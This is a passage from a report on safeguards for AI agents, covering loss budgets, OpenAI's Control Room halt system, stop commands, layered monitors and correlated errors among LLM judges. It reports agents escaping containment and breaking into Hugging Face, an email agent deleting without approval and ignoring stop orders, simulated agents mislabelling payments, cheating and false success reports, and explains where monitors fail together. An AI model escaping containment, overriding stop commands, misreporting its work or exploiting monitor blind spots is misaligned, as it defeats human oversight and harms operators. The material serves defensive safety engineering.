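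*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a budget for such losses. In the paper's example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. No agent may place an order above $50,000, and each has a limit on how often it can order. The company is prepared to lose at most $250,000 in a trading day.

On an ordinary day the agents buy independently and stay well within that limit. Then an alert about rising prices reaches all of them, and buying immediately looks sensible to each one. If every agent places a single order at its cap, the company commits $2.5 million. A gate that checks each order separately approves them all, because no order breaks a rule.

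The proposed budget charges each action for the loss that remains after every available form of recovery. It uses this loss instead of the number of orders or their total price because a company rarely loses the whole price of an order. The company may cancel the order, return the goods or resell them. If an order costs *v* and the company recovers a share *r* of it, the charge is *v* × (1 − *r*).

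Nobody knows *r* in advance, so the system uses a cautious estimate. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% on average, but in the worst 5% of cases it recovers less than about 48%. The system therefore charges 52% of the price against the budget, which covers the loss in 95% of cases. A $40,000 order costs the company $10,000 on average, and the system charges $20,800. Twelve such orders use $249,600 of the $250,000 budget, so the system refuses a thirteenth.

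A separate pricing service, not the agent, sets the charge based on the tool, the request and a description of what the tool does. It charges anything it can't identify at the highest matching rate. This extends the previous section's reversibility classes by attaching an amount of money to each action.

### Reserve, confirm and cancel

Two agents acting at the same moment could each find $21,000 left in the budget and each spend $20,800. To prevent this, the system reserves the money before an agent places an order. It checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and refuses the order if it would exceed any of them. Otherwise, it reserves the amount in all three budgets in one indivisible operation, so no other agent can claim the same money in between.

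When the order goes through, the system confirms the reservation and the reserved amount becomes committed. If the order doesn't go through, the system cancels the reservation and the money becomes available again. The table tracks the company's budget in an invented example, in which ten orders of $40,000 have already gone through and agents A, B and C each try to place another.

| Event | Reserved | Committed | Available |
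|---|---|---|---|
| Ten orders are complete | $0 | $208,000 | $42,000 |
| The system reserves A's charge | $20,800 | $208,000 | $21,200 |
| The system reserves B's charge | $41,600 | $208,000 | $400 |
| C asks to order, and the system refuses | $41,600 | $208,000 | $400 |
| A's order goes through | $20,800 | $228,800 | $400 |
| The supplier turns down B's order | $0 | $228,800 | $21,200 |
| C asks again, and the system reserves its charge | $20,800 | $228,800 | $400 |

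If B's request had timed out, cancelling the reservation would have been unsafe because the supplier might have accepted the order. It is safer to keep the reservation until somebody has checked, much as *Agent libOS* charges the maximum when an outcome is unclear. A second confirmation of the same order must also have no effect, or repeated messages would use up the budget.

### What happened in 300 simulated runs

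Mohammadi simulated the 50 agents 300 times. For a short period in each run, the price alert made every agent a hundred times as likely to propose an order. With only the individual caps, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged about $600,000, 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, they never exceeded the limit and averaged about $120,000, 0.48 times the limit.

The 0.48 follows from the cautious pricing. At a charge of 52%, a full budget of $250,000 allows about $481,000 of orders, and the company loses an average of 25% of that, or about $120,000. The remaining $130,000 of the budget is the margin for worse outcomes.

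With 1,000 agents and the same $250,000 limit, the individual caps allowed losses of 48 times the limit, while the shared budget still held them near 0.48 times the limit. The 48-fold figure adds little evidence, because 20 times as many agents place about 20 times as many orders. It is still a useful warning to a company that adds agents without revising their caps, since the individual caps were safe with only ten agents.

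An alternative with less overhead is a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once recorded losses reach the limit. Total losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss reports immediately, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the reports arrived 50 time steps late, which was as long as the rush of orders lasted. That was almost as bad as no shared control. The delays in cloud billing data described earlier would weaken a circuit breaker in the same way.

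The shared budget reduced useful work as well as losses. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during the rush. After it was used up, it also blocked routine orders until the next period. Some of the blocked orders may have been good purchases, since buying before a price rises further is often sensible. The budget admits orders that arrive while there is room, regardless of how good they are.

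Operators can change this balance by raising the budget or by giving each workflow its own. Doubling the budget to $500,000 allowed more orders, but losses then exceeded the company's $250,000 limit in 33% of runs. Separate budgets were better at containing a single faulty workflow. Without them, a faulty workflow cut its neighbour's work to 48% of normal, and a sub-budget of 60% of the total raised this to 89%.

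Letting an approver admit up to 50 more orders per period restored 93% of the traffic after the rush and added $75,000 of risk that the approver had accepted. In practice, a person who receives 50 similar requests in a row might approve them out of habit, as many users of coding agents do.

### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits the sum of the charges, so it limits real losses only if the charges are high enough. When Mohammadi halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the accounts showed no sign of the problem. Charges four times too high were safe but allowed only 5% of the proposed spending. An operator would soon notice that charges were too high because agents would report refusals or stop working, so it is better to start with high charges and lower them as evidence accumulates.

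Wrong labels are especially dangerous. When the simulated agents deliberately labelled final payments as refundable, the system allowed about $1 million of them, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. An honest mistake in a tool's description would also make the system charge too little against the budget. The disagreements over reversibility labels in the previous section suggest that such mistakes would be common.

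Charges that are correct for individual orders can still be too low in total when many orders lose money for the same reason. A charge that covers the loss on 95% of individual orders works well for a group if the orders go badly for unrelated reasons, because good recoveries on some usually offset poor recoveries on others. But if a price spike collapses, every agent may try to return or resell the same goods at once. In the simulation, this cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The twelve $40,000 orders would then lose about $360,000, while the accounts still showed $249,600. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of such runs.

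Raising the charges when a rush begins helps only if the system detects the rush almost immediately, because otherwise many of the orders will already have gone through. In a rush lasting 50 time steps, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs when the system reacted five steps late. When it reacted ten steps late, it did no better than a system that never reacted.

Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to test whether agents act together like this. Agents working on the same task tended to take the same outside actions, and a single planted instruction led to the same action in 84% of runs on average. This supports the assumption that a shared trigger can produce a rush. However, these were separate runs of benchmark tasks, so they can't show how often a company's agents receive the same trigger at the same time.

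Nobody has yet tested the whole system on real purchases. The simulation didn't include refunds or the full sequence of reserving, confirming and cancelling a charge. It drew prices from known probabilities, which a company would have to estimate. In a separate speed test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second, with the accounts kept in one computer's memory. A working system would take longer because it would also have to save the accounts and keep them consistent across several computers.

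For purchases, a cap on the total price of all orders avoids the pricing problem. If a company sets the cap at $250,000, it can't lose more than that on the orders, even if they all go wrong together and it recovers nothing. The cap would allow only six of the $40,000 orders instead of twelve. In a simulation with both refundable and final payments, the system that counted expected loss against the budget allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on total price. A company could reasonably start with the simple cap and switch only after it has records of what it recovers. A deleted database has no purchase price to cap, so the operator must either estimate the loss or require approval for each deletion.

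## Stopping an agent that is already running

Gates and budgets block an action before it happens. If a harmful action gets through, the operator has to halt the agent, and the damage depends on how long that takes. OpenAI has published figures for its research systems, where a central system called Control Room can halt any job. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, includes Control Room among its safeguards.

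OpenAI had strong reasons to want a system that could stop running agents. In July 2026, its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI again paused training, as well as evaluation, of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

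### What Control Room can stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that tracks all research jobs that run a model, including training, evaluations and data processing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it either raises an alert or orders a stop by sending the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses, so the agent can't choose another action.

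People can also order a halt. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

After a stop order, the job may continue for up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. A Japanese report on the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), points out that this design has the advantage of working even if the researcher who wrote the job's program never gave it a stop function.

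If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, all requests from frontier research jobs fail until it recovers. One fault could therefore stop the company's most important research. That risk is acceptable in research because a training run that regularly saves its state loses only the work since the last save. It would be harder to justify for an agent that handles live payments.

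Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which have separate arrangements for taking a model offline. A customer whose coding agent is deleting files needs another way to stop it.

OpenAI also tries to limit what an agent can reach before anyone stops it. A sandbox restricts the model's access, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these layers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. These tests can reveal a gap before an agent gets through it during an ordinary job. But even if these models fail to get out, a stronger one might succeed, so OpenAI still needs to be able to stop the job.

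### Three delays before a halt works

The 35 seconds cover only the last of three delays. Somebody or something must first notice the failure, then order the stop, and then the stop must take effect. If damage accumulates at a steady rate *r*, the total is

damage = *r* × (time to notice + time to order + time to take effect)

In the September incident, most of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. Monitoring raised the alert within 15 minutes, and the person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, for a total of up to 168 minutes. If the alert had triggered a working 35-second halt, the job would have ended within 16 minutes.

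Waiting for human review delays a halt. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. Ruling out a false alarm could take up to 30 minutes more, so an hour could pass before anyone ordered a stop. Skipping the review saves time but lets every false alarm halt a job, which seems acceptable for research that can resume from a saved state.

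Noticing problems sooner also costs money. OpenAI runs inexpensive detectors on every token and passes suspicious activity to slower, more thorough automated investigators. It estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

### How much damage 35 seconds allows

The cleanup script described earlier deleted about 48,000 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, a 35-second delay would allow about 16,000 deletions. This estimate gives only a sense of scale because it combines figures from two unrelated systems, a script on a developer's computer and a halt in OpenAI's research clusters. It also assumes that noticing the problem and ordering the stop took no time. If those two steps had taken 68 seconds, the script would have finished by the time the halt took effect.

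Even stopping the model's output instantly might not have saved any files, because the agent had already started the script, which could keep running without the model. To save the remaining files, the operator would have had to stop the script itself.

The same calculation for the report's other cases gives very different results:

| Failure | Duration | Loss in 35 seconds at the average rate | What a halt to the model's output could do |
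|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | The whole database | Nothing once the agent had sent the request |
| Cleanup script | 103 seconds | About 16,000 files | Nothing while the script ran by itself |
| Accounting agent | Under an hour | About $490 of $50,000 | Prevent most of the loss if someone noticed early |
| Machines rented to scan DN42 | 24 hours | Less than $3 of $6,531 | Prevent new rentals, but not charges for existing machines |

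A halt is most useful against failures that build up through many decisions by the model, such as a stuck loop or a long series of unwanted emails. It can't limit a deletion that takes one request. Preventing that requires a gate or narrower permissions. For failures in between, the time needed to notice them matters most, as it did for the circuit breaker in the purchasing simulation. An automatic trip wire, such as Claude Code's limit on repeated denials, can trigger a halt without waiting for a person.

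### Stop messages and shutdown from outside

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an agent running on her computer. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox.

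This time the agent started deleting without approval and continued despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone. She described running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" in a post quoted in Fortune (2026).

The story comes from Yue's own account, and reports differ about the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete. The basic claim that stop messages failed is credible, because Yue saw it happen and the story embarrassed her.

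Yue said the agent had lost the approval instruction when its harness condensed the conversation. That could explain why it began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop in new messages. She noticed the problem and ordered a stop quickly, so the failure came at the third stage, when the order should have taken effect.

A stop message sent to a running agent can fail in two ways. The harness may hold it until the current tool call ends, and the model may continue even after receiving it. A stop command sent from a phone can be reliable if the harness recognises it and ends the run without involving the model.

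| Method | What has to work | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the conversation | The harness delivers the message, and the model complies | Everything, until the model complies |
| Refusal of further model output | The service running the model blocks the job | Commands and background programs that the agent has already started |
| Ending the agent's process | The operator can reach the computer and has permission to end the process | Separate programs, scheduled jobs and work on other computers |
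| Revoking credentials | Each outside service rejects the old credential | Damage to local files, and requests that a service has already accepted |

Revoking credentials can stop programs that the operator doesn't know about. If a background job is using a company's cloud password to delete data, the provider can reject its next request once the password is revoked, wherever the job is running. But some credentials remain valid until they expire, and an agent may find another one, as the PocketOS agent did, so it makes sense to end the process as well.

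Revoking an agent's credentials and stopping its programs are both easier with some preparation. If the agent has credentials that nothing else uses, revoking them won't also shut down the company's website. If it runs in a separate virtual machine, the operator can shut down everything inside at once instead of searching for programs the agent left running. Neither step cancels a server the agent has rented elsewhere, so the operator also needs a list of anything the agent has created outside the machine.

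### Leaving the system in a safe state

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving 200,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one, in 200 batches of 1,000. Each batch is a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. The operator ends the process during batch 120.

The database discards the unfinished batch, which leaves 119,000 records in the new table and 81,000 in the old one. No record is damaged, but a program that reads only one table will miss a large share of the customers. The operator must finish the move, reverse it or change the program to read both tables, perhaps while customers are complaining.

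A safer migration would copy the records and keep the old table in use until somebody had checked the new one. The operator could then stop the agent at any point without losing access to any customer's records. If customers can change their details during the copying, the migration must also copy those changes before switching to the new table.

A system is in a safe state if it can stay as it is without further harm until a person decides what to do next. Its data must be usable, and nothing the agent started can still be causing damage or running up charges. The operator also needs a record, kept outside the agent, of which steps have finished and which have an unknown outcome.

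In *See what's happening. Control what happens next*, Temporal, which sells software for running multi-step processes, gives the example of a customer who has paid for an order that nobody has started to prepare for delivery. If an operator stops the agent at this point, the customer is left without the goods or a refund. Temporal keeps a history of completed steps, so staff could see the payment and either send the goods or refund the customer. Without this history, a restarted agent might charge the customer again, much like the agents that repeated a bank transfer after returning to a checkpoint. The history can include only steps that the agent carries out through Temporal.

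The operator also has to choose between stopping at once and letting the current step finish. If each batch in the migration takes three seconds, waiting for the current one to finish causes little delay and avoids an interrupted write. But three more seconds of the cleanup script would have deleted about 1,400 files. Developers should offer both kinds of stop and put a time limit on the delayed one, so that the agent still halts if the step never finishes.

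### The stop provision in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state".

The duty to build in this ability falls on providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name. Organisations that use the system must also, under Article 26, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which matters here because a stop button is little help if nobody present is allowed to press it.

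High-risk uses include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An ordinary coding agent or personal email assistant usually isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't have required a stop button for Yue's agent. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which covers most of the work Control Room supervises.

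The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 14 sets no maximum time for a halt, and the Act doesn't define a safe state, so each provider will have to work out both for its own system. A delay that is acceptable for a hiring tool could be far too long for a system that controls a power supply.

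## How several safeguards work together

A stop button works only on failures that last long enough for someone to press it, and every other safeguard also misses some failures.

| Safeguard | What it watches | When it acts | What it depends on | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call and spending caps (the accounting agent) | The number and price of paid calls | Before each call | A counter that includes retries and that no inner loop resets | Damage that costs little to cause |
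| OpenHands' stuck detector | The latest calls and their results | After several repeats | Exact matches | Reworded repeats |
| Narrow credentials (PocketOS) | Which requests a login may make | When the outside service receives the request | No broader token within the agent's reach | Mistakes inside the permitted area |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Before each risky action | A model's judgement of what the user agreed to | Actions loosely related to a real request |
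| Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility gate | The class of each tool call | Before the call | Correct labels | Mislabelled tools, and harmful calls that a person approves |
| Mohammadi's loss budget | Estimated permanent losses across all agents | Before each order | High enough charges | Many losses with the same cause |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Research jobs that run a model | At the job's next request for output, within 35 seconds | Somebody or something noticing in time | Single requests, and programs already running |

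The main argument for using several safeguards at once is that they mostly miss different problems. A call cap, for example, counts the reworded searches that a stuck detector misses. But the reversibility gate and the loss budget both depend on an accurate description of the tool, so one wrong description can make both fail.

### Five safeguards for an accounting agent

Suppose the company that lost $50,000 rebuilds its accounting agent with five safeguards. The safeguards' settings are invented, but the price of $3.33 a call and the rate of about four calls a second come from the incident.

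| Safeguard | Setting | Stuck loop | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition rule | Puts a record on a list for staff after three identical calls with the same error | Acts first if the calls are identical, after $10 | Has nothing to compare |
| Call cap | Ends the run after 300 paid calls | Acts first if the calls vary, after $1,000 | Is far from its limit |
| Gate on irreversible calls | Holds deletions and unrecognised calls until a person approves | Allows the calls, because formatting a record changes nothing | Acts first, before the command runs |
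| Loss budget | Refuses any call that would take the day's estimated permanent loss above $5,000 | Charges nothing | Refuses the command if a person has wrongly approved it |
| External halt | Shuts down the agent's virtual machine within 30 seconds of the 600th call in an hour, or when a person orders it | Ends the run at about $2,400 if the other counts fail | Comes too late |

In the stuck loop, the formatting tool fails on a corrupted record and the agent tries again. If it sends the same call each time, the repetition rule stops the retries within a second, and the agent moves on to the next record. If it changes an argument on every attempt, the call cap ends the run after about 72 seconds. A programming error might reset the cap's counter, so the external halt relies on a separate program that counts calls as they leave the company's network.

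In the deletion case, the agent mistakes the live billing table for a leftover copy and requests a command to remove it. The gate holds the command. If a hurried employee approves it, the loss budget still blocks it because the estimated loss of $50,000 exceeds the $5,000 limit. This backup works only if the estimate doesn't come from the label that the gate uses. The company could base the estimate on the number of rows the command would remove.

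The loss budget acts first when an agent does a little damage many times. Suppose the agent posts wrong corrections to the ledger, each on a different record and each costing about $40 in staff time to fix. No call repeats, and the gate allows the entries because staff can reverse them. The loss budget blocks the 126th correction. If each correction takes two calls, the agent is still 50 calls short of the call cap at that point.

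None of the five safeguards would prevent the deletion if the agent ran a script that connected directly to the database. The company can prevent this by denying the agent a command line and giving it a database login that can't delete tables. The company also needs a backup that the login can't access.

### Blocking on one alarm or on agreement

When two checks judge the same action, the developer has to decide whether either may block it or both must agree. If either may block, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either one holds up harmless work. Requiring agreement has the opposite effect. For independent errors, with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂:

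| Rule | Combined miss rate | Combined false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either may block | *m*₁*m*₂ | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ |
| Both must agree | *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂ | *f*₁*f*₂ |

With three monitors, a majority vote is also possible. The next table assumes that each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are again independent.

| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked, per 1,000 |
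|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 10 |
| Any of the three may block | 0.1% | About 30 |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 0.3 |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.001 |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the any-may-block rule produces about 30 false alarms for each real one, enough to make people approve prompts out of habit. A majority vote would produce fewer false alarms, but it suits only monitors that look for the same failure. In the accounting design, the repetition rule will never flag a deletion that the gate flags, so each safeguard has to be able to block an action alone.

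Auto mode blocks an action only if both its filter and its reasoning stage flag it. In Anthropic's March tests, the reasoning stage allowed about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, which cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also allowed about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, which raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the auto mode classifier alone missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, 110 would have got through, and if both had to agree to block it, 916 would have. The first rule would have let through about 100 if their errors had been independent. But the testers were less likely to catch the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked.

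### One cause that defeats several monitors

If three safeguards each miss 10% of problems, multiplying their miss rates gives a 0.1% chance that a problem gets past all three. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether safety techniques share weaknesses, applies the same calculation to ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time and gets a one in ten billion chance that all of them fail. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several components, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that this can cancel the benefit of having spare components.

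The usual way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on systems whose parts fail together, credits the model to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The model divides each component's failures into independent ones and ones that strike the whole group at once. The beta factor, β, is the share that strikes the whole group. If each of *n* monitors misses a share *q* of dangerous actions, then together they miss approximately

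β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

For three monitors with *q* = 10% and β = 10%, the shared cause contributes 1% and the independent misses contribute 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The total miss rate is about 1.1%, nearly 11 times the 0.1% expected if the monitors were independent. Adding a fourth monitor would lower it only to 1.01%, and even ten monitors would still miss 1%, whereas halving β with three monitors would lower it to 0.59%. Once there are two or three monitors, looking for causes of failure they share is usually better than adding another.

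According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, well-designed redundant equipment typically has a β between 1% and 10%, or higher if the parts share their design, environment or maintenance. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, looks for such similarities when identifying groups of components that could fail together. When it assesses a deficiency in one component, it also adjusts the estimated chance that the same deficiency has affected the others. According to another NRC report, this adjustment often adds substantially to the assessed risk. An operator could apply the same reasoning to an agent's safeguards. If a wrong label lets a deletion through the gate, the loss budget may have the same fault.

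Chemical plants use a method called layers of protection analysis, which estimates how often an accident would start and how much each safeguard reduces the risk. The British Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) sets out the method's rules, which support the process-industry standard IEC 61511. A safeguard must be effective and independent of both the other safeguards and the event that starts the accident. For an agent, that event is usually the agent's own mistake. A check that accepts the agent's explanation of a deletion is therefore not independent, which is a good reason for auto mode to withhold the agent's messages from its classifier.

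The standard also limits the credit engineers can claim for safeguards in a plant's ordinary control system. According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from each such safeguard and may count no more than two in one accident scenario. An agent's harness is similar to that control system. The repetition rule, call cap, gate and loss budget could all run in the harness, and one crash or faulty update could disable all four. Under the plant rule, they would count as at most two safeguards. Moving the loss budget to a separate service would help more than adding a fifth check to the harness.

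### Shared errors among language models

Checks that use models from different companies may not be independent, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two of the 71 models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size.

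These percentages measure which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. A monitor that only allows or blocks has just one way to miss a dangerous action, so the operator needs to know how often two monitors miss the same one. Error consistency, an older measure, comes closer to this:

*k* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap.

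*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extended this measure to include the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. When nine models graded the answers of 39 others, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agent may therefore approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. The models are now old and were tested on exam questions, so the trend toward similar mistakes may not have continued.

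Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel of nine was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent voting would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those items may be ambiguous, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correct answer is often clearer when judges assess a dangerous command.

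In the most relevant test, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) used a list of 174 text patterns and four language-model judges to check 1,119 actions by agents. The correct decision was to block 560 of them.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
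| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

In the beta-factor model, the figures for the two judges imply a β of about 46%, far above the usual range for equipment. With that β, three monitors that each miss 10% would together miss about 4.6%. Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help. Yang couldn't tell whether the judges miss the same actions because the models share a weakness or because some dangerous actions are hard for any model to recognise.

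The patterns did much better as a second check alongside a judge, but Yang's data don't prove that the two are independent. On risky commands collected by another team, the patterns and the judge missed many of the same ones. The patterns also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems, which they weren't written to cover. Even if two checks are independent, one that misses half of the dangerous actions will let through about half of those the other misses.

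One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a request for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. The higher figure applies to an agent that runs overnight with nobody to answer such requests.

Even models with different weaknesses can fail together if they receive the same wrong information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of agents that vote on an action. If an out-of-date inventory lists a production volume as staging, three different models may all approve its deletion. Their agreement may make an operator more confident, although it adds no evidence about the volume. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that checking models for contradictions doesn't solve the problem, because models that consistently make the same error don't contradict each other. A better check would be to look up which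 service is using the volume in the hosting company's system.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding agents can also reduce how much checking each one does. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between them.

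With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's strength or from its results on another task.

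The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix the problem. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The evidence has weaknesses, because the model was given each run's outcome before it labelled the transcript, and the link was much less clear in the news task.

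Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested agents that build software, so the result applies to monitors only by analogy. A call cap works the same way however many other safeguards exist, but a model or a person may check less carefully when another check follows. The accounting company could reduce that risk by making one person responsible for what happens to the ledger and letting them change any of the five safeguards.

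Delegation can also make an action look authorised when it isn't. When Claude Code's agent hands work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of a user's message, so a classifier that watched only the second agent would treat the task as approved. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task at delegation, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews the second agent's full history before the results go back to the first agent. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning but doesn't discard the work.

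### One general monitor or several narrow ones

A general monitor is a capable model that reads the whole run and looks for any kind of problem. Its main advantage is that it can use context to connect distant steps, such as a vague request at step 2 and a deletion at step 40, when a repetition rule and a list of forbidden commands would miss both. It may also detect a failure that nobody thought to write a rule for.

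*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at distinguishing agents that cheat on a task from agents that honestly fail. In one of its tests, a small monitor with 8 billion parameters flagged 48 of 162 honest failures. An even smaller one flagged only three, but it rarely flagged anything. That test included just four attempts at cheating, so it gives little evidence of how often the monitors miss cheating.

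A narrow monitor can outperform a general one on the failure it was built for. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers that score the words in a run found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge, and they ran 3,300 times faster. False success made up 3% of failures in one kind of customer-service work and nearly half in others, so an operator would have to calibrate the classifier for each use.

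Narrow monitors are also easier to test and keep stable. A developer can check a repetition rule in a minute with a scripted loop, and the rule will behave the same way next month, while a hosted model may not. When Yang was collecting verdicts from Claude Opus 5, an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each call. An operator who relies on a general monitor should log the model name and repeat the tests when it changes.

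False alarms limit how many monitors of either kind an operator can add. In Yang's main test, three judges flagged 16, 18 and 4 of 379 harmless actions. At those rates, the three together would interrupt between 47 and 100 of every 1,000 harmless actions, depending on how often they flagged the same ones. Real work probably contains fewer borderline cases than these test sets, as auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate suggests. But rates can also be much higher. When Yang repeated the test with an earlier version of Claude Sonnet, it flagged 76 harmless actions, compared with six in records from an earlier collection with the same version.

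On this evidence, the best combination is one capable general monitor and a few fixed rules for the worst foreseeable actions. A second general monitor would add cost and false alarms but would probably miss many of the same actions. Gusto, a payroll software company, already combines fixed rules with a general monitor. According to Anthropic, the tool traffic of Gusto's agents passes through a proxy with fixed guards and narrow permissions before auto mode checks it.

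A monitor's individual accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will add to existing safeguards. Yang added a set of cloud rules to the text patterns, which cut the patterns' misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. Before adding a monitor, an operator should collect the dangerous actions that get past the existing safeguards and count how many of them the new monitor catches.

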